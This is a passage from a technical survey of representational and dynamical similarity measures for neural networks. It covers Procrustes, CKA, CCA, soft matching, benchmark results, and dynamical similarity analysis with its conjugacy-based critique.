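The Procrustes shape distance is the mismatch left by a rotation fit after both matrices have been scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1. The squared distance is 2 − 2s, where s = T/(‖X‖‖Y‖) is the normalised Procrustes score and T is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Williams and colleagues also use the angle θ = arccos s. Both measures decrease as s increases, so they rank pairs of networks in the same order.

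Khosla and Williams proposed the soft matching distance for cases where individual units matter. Treat each unit as a list of its responses to the n inputs. If the networks have equal widths, the method pairs off their units so that the total squared distance between paired lists is as small as possible. If the widths differ, a unit can divide its weight among several partners. The method then minimises

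Σ P_ij ‖x_i − y_j‖²,

where P_ij ≥ 0 is the weight on the pair (i, j), each unit of A has total weight 1/d_A, and each unit of B has total weight 1/d_B. The distance is the square root of the minimum. A related score uses the correlation between x_i and y_j instead of their distance, and maximises the weighted average.

The fixed weights matter because a simpler rule, which matches each unit to its most similar partner, can make a wide network look very similar to networks that are unlike each other. In an example from Khosla and Williams, two three-unit networks have nothing in common, and a third network contains copies of all six units. The simpler rule gives each small network a perfect similarity score of 1 with the third, while soft matching gives 0.5.

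For each measure, the table lists the changes that leave its score the same, and its score for the loop (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0), (0, −1) compared with the unit circle.

| Score | Formula | What it ignores | Loop and circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft matching correlation | Average correlation of matched units | Order of the units, shift, positive rescaling of each unit | 1 |
| Procrustes | T/(‖X‖‖Y‖) | Rotation, reflection, shift, overall size | 0.949 |
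| Linear CKA | ‖XᵀY‖²/(‖XᵀX‖‖YᵀY‖) | The same as Procrustes | 0.857 |
| RSA | Spearman correlation of distances | The same, and any change that keeps the distances in order | 0 |
| CCA | Average of ρ_i or ρ_i² | Any invertible affine map of either network | 1 |
| SVCCA | CCA on the main components | The same as CCA, if the map doesn't change which components remain | 1 |
| PWCCA | Σα_iρ_i/Σα_i | Shift, overall size, any invertible linear map of B | 1 |

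Apart from the shift, the soft matching correlation ignores exactly the changes that a ReLU layer's later weights can undo. It is also the only score in the table that changes if we rotate the circle by 45°. It drops from 1 to 0.71 because each unit of A then has a correlation of 0.71 with its best partner.

The soft matching score changes when one network's states are rotated, so researchers can use it to test whether training favours particular axes. Procrustes and CKA scores can't be used this way because rotation doesn't change them. Khosla and Williams took two image classifiers trained from different seeds and gradually rotated the states of one. The soft matching score was highest in the original axes and fell as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. The same happened with networks of different architectures and with networks trained on different image sets.

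### How the formulas are related

If σ₁, …, σ_d are the singular values of XᵀY, the Procrustes score uses their sum and CKA uses the sum of their squares. CCA applies the same formulas to the whitened states Q_X and Q_Y, for which the singular values are the canonical correlations ρ_i. If both networks have width d, then ‖Q_X‖² = ‖Q_XᵀQ_X‖² = d, so the Procrustes formula gives the average of the ρ_i and the CKA formula gives the average of the ρ_i².

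| | Plain sum of singular values | Sum of squared singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Centred states | Procrustes score | Linear CKA |
| Whitened states | Mean canonical correlation | Mean squared canonical correlation |

For the loop and the circle, XᵀY has singular values 4 and 2, ‖X‖² = 10, and ‖Y‖² = 4, so the Procrustes score is (4 + 2)/√40 = 0.949. ‖XᵀX‖ = √(8² + 2²) = √68 and ‖YᵀY‖ = √(2² + 2²) = √8, so the CKA score is (16 + 4)/√(68 · 8) = 0.857. Whitening turns the loop into a circle, so both canonical correlations are 1.

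Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, explain the differences by considering two networks that vary along the same matched directions but by different amounts. Let a_i and b_i be the amounts, which are the singular values of X and Y. Each score then becomes the cosine of the angle between two lists:

- Procrustes compares (a₁, a₂, …) with (b₁, b₂, …).
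- CKA compares (a₁², a₂², …) with (b₁², b₂², …).
- CCA replaces every positive amount with 1.

The loop is twice as wide in one direction as in the other, so its amounts are in the ratio 2:1, while the circle's are in the ratio 1:1. The cosine of the angle between (2, 1) and (1, 1) is 0.949. Squaring the amounts gives (4, 1) and (1, 1), and the cosine drops to 0.857. For CCA, both lists are (1, 1), so the cosine is 1.

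RSA gives 0 for a different reason. The second and fourth states of the loop are 2 apart, which is the shortest of its six distances (neighbouring states are √5 apart). On the circle, the same two states are opposite each other, so their distance is tied for the longest. This reversal cancels the agreement elsewhere. An ordinary correlation of the distances, which takes their sizes into account, gives 0.53. One reversal has an unusually large effect when there are only six distances, but the example shows how much RSA can depend on the choice of correlation.

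Squaring makes CKA depend mostly on the directions with the most variance. This can push the score in either direction, as two constructed cases show:

| Network A | Network B | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction with standard deviation 10 and 99 with standard deviation 1 | Only the large direction | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 directions with variance 1 | The same, plus one new direction with variance 50 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

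In the first case, B has lost 99 of A's 100 directions and half its variance, but CKA is almost perfect. In the second, B contains everything in A plus a new direction, so any linear readout of A's states can also be computed from B's. The new direction holds about 5% of B's variance, but it nearly halves CKA. A few extreme activations, or one class of inputs that lies far from the rest, could produce such a direction.

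### What a fitted map adds

A fitted map predicts which state of network B corresponds to a new state of network A, but none of these scores does. For the new state (1, 1), the rotation with scale predicts (0.6, 0.6) and the affine map predicts (0.5, 1). We can check both predictions by giving B the input that produced A's state.

A fitted map also shows where the networks differ. A researcher can list the inputs, time steps or directions with the largest residuals, whereas a CKA of 0.857 could come from a slight mismatch everywhere or a large one in a few places. The map can also convert a direction in one network's state space into the matching direction in the other's. If weights v recover a feature from B's states, the weights Rv recover the same feature from A's, to the extent that the fit is good.

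A map can be fitted on some inputs and tested on others. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) does this for Procrustes, soft matching and linear prediction, and reports averages over five splits of the data. CKA and RSA don't produce a map, so a researcher can recompute them on new inputs but cannot test a prediction. CCA produces matched directions from which a researcher can build a map, though papers usually report only the average correlation.

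Unlike the fit, CKA needs no choice of source and target and no ridge penalty, and it works directly on networks of different widths. It takes little enough compute to run on every pair of layers, so researchers can use it to help choose which layers to fit, as long as they account for that search when estimating the fit expected by chance.

### Distances between many networks

Sorting many networks into clusters or plotting them on a map requires a score that behaves like a distance. Williams and colleagues list three conditions: the distance is zero only for equivalent networks, it is the same in both directions, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from B to C through A is never shorter than going directly.

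A distance defined as 1 minus a similarity score can violate the triangle inequality. The loop A, the circle B, and the network C that follows only A's first coordinate are an example.

| Pair | Procrustes score s | 1 − s | Angle arccos s |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | 0.949 | 0.051 | 18.4° |
| A and C | 0.894 | 0.106 | 26.6° |
| B and C | 0.707 | 0.293 | 45.0° |

When distance is measured by 1 − s, the route from B to C through A has length 0.157 and the direct route has length 0.293, which violates the triangle inequality. A could therefore join a cluster with both B and C although B and C are far apart. The unexplained variance, 1 − R², also violates the inequality, since 0.1 + 0.2 < 0.5. The angles satisfy it, with 18.4° + 26.6° = 45.0°, so A lies exactly on the shortest path between B and C.

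Williams and colleagues prove that the Procrustes distance and its angle satisfy all three conditions. The proof requires every allowed map to preserve distances and to have an inverse that is also allowed, so it does not cover general affine maps. Whitening the states and then fitting a rotation gives a true distance that is unchanged by invertible affine maps. The arccosine of CKA is also a true distance.

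Williams and colleagues compared 48 regions of the mouse brain and found that 1 − s violated the triangle inequality for 17 of 1,128 pairs, while the standard form of RSA violated it for 14. In one layer of a large collection of image classifiers, 1 − s violated it for about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs. Violations were more common there because many of the networks were very similar, and the growth rates of 1 − s and arccos s differ most near s = 1.

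They then placed each network at a point in ordinary space so that the straight-line distances between points approximated the shape distances. With around 20 dimensions, the distances matched to within about 5% for 95% of the pairs of brain regions and about 10% for 95% of the pairs of classifiers. Using only two dimensions severely distorted the distances, so flat plots of many networks can be misleading.

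A regression on the points predicted the test accuracy of 2,000 image classifiers moderately well, even when the points came from the first layer, which has the same design in every network. The differences in that layer must have come from training, through the error signals passed back from the later layers.

### What the scores imply about linear readouts

A shape distance describes geometry, but researchers often want to know whether the same information is available in both networks. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) connects shape distances to this question. Suppose z is a list of n target values, one per input. A readout from one network approximates z as Xw, and a readout from the other approximates it as Yv. The networks are similar for this task if Xw and Yv agree.

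To derive CKA from this setup:

1. Choose w to maximise zᵀXw/n − ½‖w‖², which rewards agreement with the target and penalises large weights. The solution is w = Xᵀz/n, and the output is XXᵀz/n.
2. Do the same for network B, whose output is YYᵀz/n.
3. Multiply the outputs entry by entry and add, which gives zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz/n².
4. Average over random targets whose values are uncorrelated across inputs and have variance 1. The result is tr(XXᵀYYᵀ)/n² = ‖XᵀY‖²/n².
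5. Divide by the typical size of each network's outputs. This gives linear CKA.

If the penalty applies to the size of the output instead of the weights, the solution is ordinary least squares up to a constant factor, and the same steps give the mean squared canonical correlation. CKA and CCA therefore assume different kinds of readout. A readout with penalised weights responds weakly to directions with little variance. On the loop, its output is four times as strong for a target that follows the first coordinate as for one that follows the second, while on the circle the two outputs are equally strong.

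The average is over random targets, which assign unrelated values to similar inputs. Few real tasks do this, so a high CKA does not guarantee agreement on a particular task. Harvey and colleagues also show that, if K_X and K_Y are the two similarity tables, suitably normalised, the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_XK_Y + K_YK_X) give the agreement on the most and least favourable targets. When the task is known, the simplest check is to fit both readouts to it and compare their outputs.

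For the Procrustes distance, Harvey and colleagues prove bounds. Scale each network's states to a total size of 1, let P be the Procrustes distance, and let D be the average squared difference between the readouts' outputs, with weights penalised as above. Then

P⁴/r ≤ D ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/r,

where r is the effective number of directions in which the two similarity tables differ. It is the participation ratio introduced earlier, computed here from the absolute values of the eigenvalues of K_X − K_Y. For the loop and the circle, P² is 0.103 and r is 2, so D must be between 0.005 and 0.20. Its actual value is 0.18.

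A small P therefore forces D to be small, but a small D forces P to be small only if r is small. Suppose each network varies equally in 100 directions and the two networks have nothing in common. Then P² has its maximum value of 2, but r is 200 and D is only 0.02. D is small only because each readout's output is small. CKA, which divides by the size of the outputs, is 0.

The bounds also do not guarantee that a high Procrustes score comes with a high CKA. Harvey and colleagues cite work by Cloos and colleagues that found the two occurring together in practice, but in the constructed case with one added direction, the Procrustes score was 0.98 and CKA was 0.53. Harvey and colleagues also point out that representational geometry and function do not always correspond, citing among others *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* by Davari and colleagues.

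### Tests against known differences

To test a similarity score, researchers need pairs of networks whose true similarity they roughly know. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional image classifier from different seeds. For each layer of one copy, they used each score to find the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same depth. CKA picked that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 15.1% for the better of two versions of SVCCA, and 11.1% for PWCCA. In transformers, where all layers have the same width, every score did reasonably well, and one form of CCA was among the best. The large gap between scores may therefore be specific to the convolutional design, whose wide layers are a problem for CCA.

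A score does well on this test if it ignores differences between seeds. Ding and colleagues added a second test to check whether a score also detects real damage. They deleted the principal components of the last layer of the language model BERT one by one, starting with the smallest, and measured how accurately a linear readout could still judge the sentiment of film reviews. They counted the damage as detectable once the damaged layer scored as further from the original than a copy of the network trained from another seed did.

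| Score | Share of components deleted before the damage was detectable | Readout accuracy at that point (80% before, chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA's insensitivity is expected from the squared singular values. PWCCA did best on this test but failed the opposite one. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT copies than between the seventh layer and any other layer within one copy.

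Ding and colleagues then measured how well each score tracked differences in behaviour. They used the most accurate member of each collection of networks or layers as a reference, and computed the rank correlation between the other members' distances from the reference and their losses of accuracy.

| What differed | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Film-review sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
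| Seed and deleted components | Film-review sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences unlike the training data | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | A stress test with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The main argument for Procrustes is that it was never far behind the best score. Its average lead was small, though. It scored 0.58 across all the language tests, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. On image classifiers, Procrustes and CKA both scored about 0.3. The third row is the most surprising because the states came from ordinary sentences, yet differences between networks on these familiar inputs partly predicted how they would differ on unfamiliar ones. The last row shows that this does not always work.

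Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built a larger benchmark, *ReSi*, with 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and six tests. Two tests check whether a score tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether it can separate groups of networks trained differently: on partly random labels, on data with a misleading shortcut, or with different amounts of image or text alteration. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

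No measure was best overall. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half, and measures based on CCA tended to do worse. One of the best measures for image models was the share of nearest neighbours that two representations have in common, which few papers had used for this purpose.

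The benchmark also shows that scaling the states to a total size of 1 can greatly change how well the Procrustes distance performs. Klabunde and colleagues tested it with and without scaling on BERT models trained on correct, partly random or fully random labels. The unscaled version separated the groups with a score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and the scaled version scored only 0.49. In the same experiment with an image classifier, the two versions scored 0.70 and 0.72, and CKA scored 1. The overall size of the activations evidently contained information about training in BERT but not in the image classifier, so it is sensible to report the fit both with and without scaling for an unfamiliar kind of network.

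These tests compare classifiers, mostly at their final hidden layers, so they do not show which score is best for trajectories. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge that networks trained in the same way can work differently inside, which would make the assumed groups partly wrong.

Comparisons with brains show a different weakness of permissive scores, which may fail to distinguish the things being compared. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with human brain scans from three visual pathways. Linear prediction ranked all the models similarly in all three pathways. Soft matching placed the classifiers closest to the ventral pathway, which neuroscientists associate with recognising objects, and placed convolutional networks closer to it than transformers. This matches what neuroscientists expected, but their expectation does not independently verify the result.

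*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that recording only a few of a network's units distorts both SVCCA and CKA, and that none of the usual scores suits states that lie on a highly curved surface. A trajectory can easily be this curved. Networks can also become more alike by one score but not by another, as You and colleagues found, so two scores that respond to different things, such as Procrustes and shared neighbours, are more informative together than either alone.

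### A network as a path, with one point per layer

Shape distances also allow a different kind of trajectory, in which each point is the whole collection of states at one layer rather than the state for a single input. In *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022) describe a network as such a path, starting at the raw inputs and moving layer by layer towards the correct answers.

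Their main distance is the arccosine of CKA. Centring each layer's similarity table and scaling it to length 1 puts it on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, and the distance between two layers is the length of the arc between them. The inputs have such a table, and so do the correct labels. If G_X and G_Y are two scaled tables an angle Ω apart, the point a fraction t of the way along the shortest path between them is

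[sin((1 − t)Ω) G_X + sin(tΩ) G_Y] / sin Ω.

This lets researchers measure how far each layer has advanced along the direct route from inputs to labels and how sharply the path turns at each layer.

Lange and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers, using 1,000 test images. Training didn't straighten the path, although they had expected it to. In a 14-layer residual network, the angles between successive steps were slightly above 90° before training and moved closer to 90° during training. Only the later layers moved clearly towards the labels. Across several architectures, each 0.1 radians of progress towards the labels came with about 0.3 radians of movement in other directions. The paths were similarly roundabout under the Procrustes angle and a third distance.

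The angles moved closer to 90° during training, which is not explained by the fact that random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Lange and colleagues suggest that the distances may not reflect how hard it is to compute one layer from another, that networks may take inefficient paths, or that a single layer may be unable to move directly towards the labels. The last explanation must be at least partly true, since the space usually has more dimensions than a layer has parameters.

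Comparing the paths of different networks does not require fitting a map, as long as they all receive the same inputs. Lange and colleagues plotted the paths of residual networks of different widths and depths by relative depth, and found that they followed roughly the same route. In VGG networks, which lack the connections that carry a layer's input past it, progress along the route depended more on the absolute number of layers.

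Matching two such paths is as loose as fitting a different R at each layer, because rotating each layer separately leaves the similarity tables unchanged.

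## Checking that both networks follow the same dynamics

The fits and scores described so far compare the states that two networks visit, not how each network gets from one state to the next. Two simple pairs of systems show that either kind of agreement can occur without the other.

### Same path, different rule

In the first pair, each state has two coordinates. System A halves both coordinates at every step, so its update matrix is diag(0.5, 0.5). System B halves the first coordinate but multiplies the second by 1.5, so its matrix is diag(0.5, 1.5). If both systems start at (1, 0), the second coordinate stays at zero and both pass through (0.5, 0), (0.25, 0) and so on. The paths are identical, so a rotation fits them perfectly.

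If both systems start at (1, 0.01) instead, the second coordinate after ten steps is about 0.00001 in A and 0.58 in B. In B, that is almost 600 times as large as the first coordinate. The undisturbed paths do not show this difference between the systems.

In the second pair, each state is a single number. One system follows x → 0.5x and the other y → 0.125y. Starting from 1, the first visits 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, while the second visits 1, 0.125, 0.016, 0.002 and 0.0002. No affine map takes one path exactly onto the other, and the best one explains 89% of the variance over these five states. But the relabelling y = x³ maps the first path exactly onto the second. Because (0.5x)³ = 0.125x³, taking a step and then cubing gives the same result as cubing and then taking a step.

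### What a conjugacy preserves

The cube is an example of a conjugacy, a one-to-one relabelling φ with φ(F(h, x)) = G(φ(h), x), where F and G are the two update rules. Both φ and its inverse must also be continuous. Otherwise, the relabelling that sends 0 to 0 and every other h to 1/h would make h → 0.5h and h → 2h count as the same system, although the first shrinks its states and the second enlarges them.

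A conjugacy maps fixed points to fixed points. If F leaves h unchanged, then G(φ(h)) = φ(F(h)) = φ(h), so G leaves φ(h) unchanged. The same argument applies to cycles, and continuity ensures that stable points map to stable points. The first pair has no conjugacy because all of A's states approach (0, 0), while almost all of B's move away from it.

Speeds need not match. Near zero, one system in the second pair keeps half of its distance from the fixed point at each step and the other keeps an eighth. The cube can reconcile these rates only because it is flat at zero, which makes its inverse infinitely steep there. If φ and its inverse are both smooth, the rates have to agree. Near a fixed point h*, a network behaves approximately like the linear system

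h_t ≈ h* + (h_{t−1} − h*)J,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the update rule. A smooth conjugacy with derivative W at that point gives J_A W = W J_B, so J_A and J_B have the same eigenvalues. Whether the second pair counts as "the same dynamics" therefore depends on whether the researcher cares about rates.

### Testing a fitted map directly

If the researcher can run both networks from any chosen state, the definition suggests a test of the map from the earlier Procrustes or affine fit:

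1. Take a state h from a held-out sequence, let network A update it, and map the result into B's coordinates.
2. Map h itself into B's coordinates, and let B update it with the same input.
3. Measure the gap between the two results.
4. Repeat after small nudges to h in many directions, and over several steps.

A network whose state changes slowly produces a small gap under almost any reasonable fit, so the gap should be compared with the distance that B's state moves in one step or, for nudged states, with the size of the nudge. In the first pair, the fitted map is the identity. From (1, 0.01), A moves to (0.5, 0.005) and B to (0.5, 0.015). The gap of 0.01 is small compared with the states but as large as the nudge, so one step reveals the difference.

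A small gap is good evidence that the networks follow the same rule in the region tested, but a large gap is harder to interpret because it may only mean that φ has the wrong form. The second pair would fail this test with any affine φ except the one that sends every state to the fixed point, and that map is not one-to-one.

### Comparing fixed points across thousands of networks

We can avoid choosing φ by comparing features that every conjugacy preserves. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did this with fixed points in the large study of recurrent networks described earlier. Their four architectures were a plain recurrent network and three gated networks (UGRNN, GRU and LSTM), which learn how much of the old state to keep.

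For each network, they held the input constant, searched numerically for exact or nearly fixed points, and studied the linear approximation around each one. Besides the memory task, they used two others:

- **Sine wave:** the network receives a constant number and has to produce a sine wave whose frequency depends on it.
- **Integration:** the network receives two streams of noise and a signal that selects one of them, and has to report that stream's running total.

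On these two tasks too, SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, while the fixed points varied less.

| Task | Fixed points | Behaviour near them |
|---|---|---|
| Three-channel memory | Very similar maps of routes in all architectures | Stable points store the memories, and unstable ones route the state between them |
| Sine wave | One for each input frequency, with no systematic differences | A slightly unstable oscillation near the required frequency |
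| Integration | A line of almost fixed points, whose arrangement varied with the activation function but little with the architecture | The total accumulates along directions with eigenvalues near 1 |

The agreement is strongest for the memory task, where the maps of routes contain many points and could easily have differed. In the sine-wave task, networks have only one fixed point per frequency, so comparing fixed points reveals little and the eigenvalues are more informative. They showed the same kind of oscillation everywhere, with small but systematic differences in frequency between architectures. The clearest exception was the integration task, where plain networks stored the total along a single direction and gated networks spread it over several.

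The integration task was also the one where trained networks could resemble untrained networks more than they resembled other trained ones. Among plain recurrent networks, trained and untrained ReLU networks were on average more similar to each other by SVCCA than either group was to tanh networks.

Matching fixed points are necessary for a conjugacy but do not prove one. Two networks could share all their fixed points and still differ in a cycle, which a search for fixed points cannot find. The search can also miss fixed points, especially unstable ones. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2025) cites two search methods that found rather different sets of fixed points. The comparison also needs the update rule, which is rarely available for a brain.

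### Dynamical similarity analysis

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which needs only recorded trajectories. DSA fits a linear update rule to each network's trajectories and then compares the two rules.

A linear rule can describe a nonlinear system if the state includes enough extra quantities. Take the system (a, b) → (0.5a, 0.8b + a²), which is nonlinear because of the square. If we add c = a² as a third coordinate, the update becomes a → 0.5a, b → 0.8b + c and c → 0.25c, which is linear. In general the list of extra quantities may have to be infinite. The linear rule that acts on all functions of the state is called the Koopman operator, after Bernard Koopman, who introduced the idea in 1931. DSA approximates it as follows:

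1. **Add the recent past.** Join each state to the states at several earlier steps. These delay vectors supply the extra quantities, and they can also recover information about units that the researcher did not record.
2. **Reduce and whiten.** Keep the r main directions of the delay vectors and give them equal variance.
3. **Fit the operator.** Use regression to find the r × r matrix M_A that best predicts network A's next reduced vector from the current one. Do the same for B to get M_B.
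4. **Align the operators.** Find the orthogonal matrix R that minimises ‖RᵀM_A R − M_B‖. The minimum is the DSA distance.

R appears twice in step 4 because a change of coordinates affects both the state before the update and the state after it. If z_{t+1} = z_t M_A and w = zR, then w_{t+1} = z_t M_A R = w_t RᵀM_A R. Multiplying by R only once would rotate the arrows that show how the state moves, but not their starting points. If R were a half turn, arrows that all point towards a stable point would then point away from it, making it unstable.

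Unlike the ordinary Procrustes problem, step 4 has no closed-form solution, so Ostrow and colleagues use gradient descent, which levels off after about 200 steps. They also define an angular version of the distance, which ignores overall scale because it divides by the sizes of the two operators. It therefore gives zero for 0.5I and 1.5I, where I is the identity matrix, even though the first shrinks every state and the second enlarges it.

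The table applies the ordinary distance to the two pairs of systems, without delays.

| Pair | R² of the best affine map, undisturbed | DSA distance, undisturbed | DSA distance with small random disturbances | Conjugate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(0.5, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 1.5) | 1 | 0 | About 1 | No |
| x → 0.5x and y → 0.125y | 0.89 | 0.375 | About 0.375 | Yes |

DSA can separate the first pair only if something disturbs the second coordinate, because a regression cannot estimate how states evolve along a direction in which they never vary. Noise is therefore useful here, though it would be a nuisance in a shape comparison, and averaging over repeated runs removes it. DSA gives the wrong answer for the second pair, and later critics emphasised this kind of failure.

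### What DSA found in networks with known dynamics

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 recurrent networks of 50 units on the three-channel memory task. They computed DSA distances using 75 delays and operators of rank 100. A classifier could accurately identify a network's architecture and activation function from the Procrustes distances, but it did little better than chance with the DSA distances, which were close to zero. These findings agree with the earlier fixed-point results.

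The second test reversed the situation, using three noisy systems with different dynamics. Each modelled a different way of making a decision: one had two stable states, one had a line of stable states, and one had a single stable point. The researchers adjusted the inputs until the systems' average trajectories were indistinguishable. A classifier identified the type of system almost perfectly from DSA distances but not from Procrustes distances.

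That result shows the value of using individual noisy runs, but a linear operator is not the only way to use them. The Procrustes comparison used only the average trajectories, which were the same by design. *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* shows that shape distances that include the fluctuations around the average can also tell recurrent dynamics apart. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) made the problem harder by choosing input noise that also gave the three systems the same noise correlations at each time step. Its distance, which accounts for how fluctuations at one time relate to those at later times, still separated them.

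The other two tests used a model of the cells that track an animal's head direction. The model's stable states form a ring. When Ostrow and colleagues bent the ring without breaking it, the DSA distance from the original stayed between 0.05 and 0.12 radians, while the Procrustes distance grew. They then removed neurons to turn the ring into a line. A parameter α measured how much of the connection remained, and the ring was complete only at α = 1. The DSA distance from the line at α = 0 stayed near zero for most of the range and then jumped almost to π/2.

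The jump came at about α = 0.9, when the states still formed a line. Ostrow and colleagues expected an early jump because the data were noisy. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the test, and the distance began to rise at around 0.7. DSA therefore responds to a change from line to ring but does not locate it exactly.

DSA can also treat training itself as a trajectory, with one state per training epoch. Ostrow and colleagues applied it in this way to summary statistics of image classifiers trained with four learning rules. A linear classifier using the DSA distances identified the rule 88.5% of the time, compared with about 55% for a linear classifier in earlier work on the same data. Accuracy averaged 81% over a wide range of settings for the delays and rank.

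Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, ran a separate test with less artificial differences. They used recurrent networks and a task composed of simpler subtasks, with 72 networks in each training condition. Some networks first practised all the subtasks, some practised only a few, and others were left untrained. Earlier work suggested that the more subtasks a network had practised, the more its dynamics should resemble those of a network trained freely on the whole task. DSA ranked the conditions in this order, but CKA and Procrustes did not.

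The DSA distance between two networks also predicted the difference in their accuracy, though it explained only 12% of the variance. It was not sensitive to gradual increases in how much the two networks' training overlapped. In a simpler test with noisy copies of the same chaotic trajectory, changes in noise affected DSA the least, but its distances were also the furthest from zero. A DSA distance is therefore hard to interpret without a reference value from networks known to have the same dynamics, such as copies of one network run with different noise.

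### Faster and input-aware versions

DSA takes 30 seconds to a few minutes to compare one pair of networks on a graphics processor, and 240 networks form 28,680 pairs. A version by Behrad and colleagues ran about 15 times faster in the ring tests. It chooses the rank automatically by discarding singular values too small to distinguish from noise, and it relaxes the requirement that R stay exactly orthogonal at every step of the search.

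When two matrices are exact rotations of each other, the correct distance between them is zero. In tests on such pairs, the best new solver found this answer clearly more often than the original did. Some of the distance that DSA measures between two networks can therefore come from a search that stopped too early.

An even faster approach compares only the eigenvalues of the two operators. Behrad and colleagues object that this misses real differences. They show two nonlinear systems with the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors, which their method distinguishes and the eigenvalue method does not. Whether that is an advantage depends on the question. Two linear systems with the same set of distinct eigenvalues are always conjugate, because some invertible matrix transforms one into the other, so a method that distinguishes them is detecting a difference in shape that conjugacy ignores.

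DSA ignores inputs, so it can find a difference between two similar systems that merely receive different inputs. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) developed *InputDSA* to address this. Ignoring inputs can also hide a real difference. In the earlier example, one network generates an oscillation and the other copies it from its input, but a regression without inputs fits the same operator to both on undisturbed runs.

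*Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) describes the calculation. In the row notation used here, the fitted model is

z_{t+1} = z_t M + s_t N,

where s_t is the input, M describes the network's internal dynamics and N describes how the input enters. The method compares the networks' controllability matrices, which list the effect of an input after one step, two steps and so on: N, NM, NM², …. Rotating the state by R turns each entry NM^k into NM^kR. R now appears only once, so an ordinary Procrustes fit can align the two lists. The resulting distance splits into a part for the internal dynamics and a part for the input.

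The study applied this to reinforcement-learning agents with recurrent networks, which took the latest observation, previous action and previous reward as input. Such a model can separate M from N only if the inputs vary in ways that the current state does not predict. If the copying network always receives the same smooth oscillation, its next state can be predicted from either its current state or the input, so the regression cannot separate their effects.

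### The objection that DSA does not test for conjugacy

In the August 2023 preprint, Ostrow and colleagues suggested that DSA might measure how far two systems are from having the same topology, and hoped to prove it later. In the published version, they state that DSA measures how far two systems are from being conjugate, and support this by proving that conjugate systems have Koopman operators with the same eigenvalues.

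Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue in *Beyond DSA* that this does not justify step 4. They claim that an orthogonal match between two operators is neither necessary nor sufficient for a conjugacy, even if the operators are estimated without error.

Conjugate systems can have a nonzero distance between their fitted operators, because relabelling the states usually changes functions of the state in a way that is not a rotation. For example, x → 0.5x and y → 0.125y are conjugate, and their fitted operators are the single numbers 0.5 and 0.125. The only orthogonal 1 × 1 matrices are 1 and −1, which leave these numbers unchanged, so the distance stays at 0.375. Adding delays does not reduce it, because on an undisturbed path every earlier state is a fixed multiple of the current one.

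The whitening in step 2 prevents the simplest form of this problem in DSA. As shown earlier, whitening turns an invertible linear map between two sets of states into a rotation, so if the analysis keeps all the directions, the operators also differ only by a rotation. Whitening does not prevent the problem when the relabelling is nonlinear, or when the reduction to r directions keeps different information from the two networks.

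An orthogonal match is not sufficient because many rotations of functions do not come from any relabelling of states. For example, a relabelling always leaves a constant function constant, but a rotation can exchange it with one that varies. Godara and colleagues also give an example with exact operators. One system consists of all two-way infinite sequences of fair coin tosses, with an update that shifts each sequence by one place. The other is the same except that it uses rolls of a fair three-sided die. The Koopman operators of the two systems are identical up to an infinite-dimensional version of a rotation. But the coin system has two fixed points, all heads and all tails, while the die system has three. A conjugacy would have to match the fixed points one to one, so none exists.

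Ostrow and colleagues had already offered a partial answer. They note that a researcher who cares only about conjugacy can let R be any invertible matrix, though the result is then no longer a true distance. This would remove some false differences but add false matches, because R could be many other matrices in addition to the rotations already allowed.

### Searching over relabellings of states

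Godara and colleagues propose conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), which allows only matrices that come from a relabelling. The researcher supplies a family of candidate relabellings φ_θ, where θ stands for one or more adjustable numbers, and chooses a list of functions with which to describe each system. For each θ, the method then:

1. Uses regression to find the matrix P that best predicts the second system's functions, evaluated at φ_θ(x), from the first system's functions, evaluated at x.
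2. Computes ‖M_A P − P M_B‖/‖P‖, which is zero if relabelling and updating give the same result in either order.

The score is the lowest value over all θ. In the cube example, the functions x, x² and x³ describe the first system, so M_A = diag(0.5, 0.25, 0.125), and y alone describes the second, so M_B = 0.125. The relabelling y = x³ selects the third function, so P is the column (0, 0, 1). M_A P and P M_B both equal (0, 0, 0.125), so the score is 0. The relabelling y = x makes P the column (1, 0, 0) and gives a value of 0.375.

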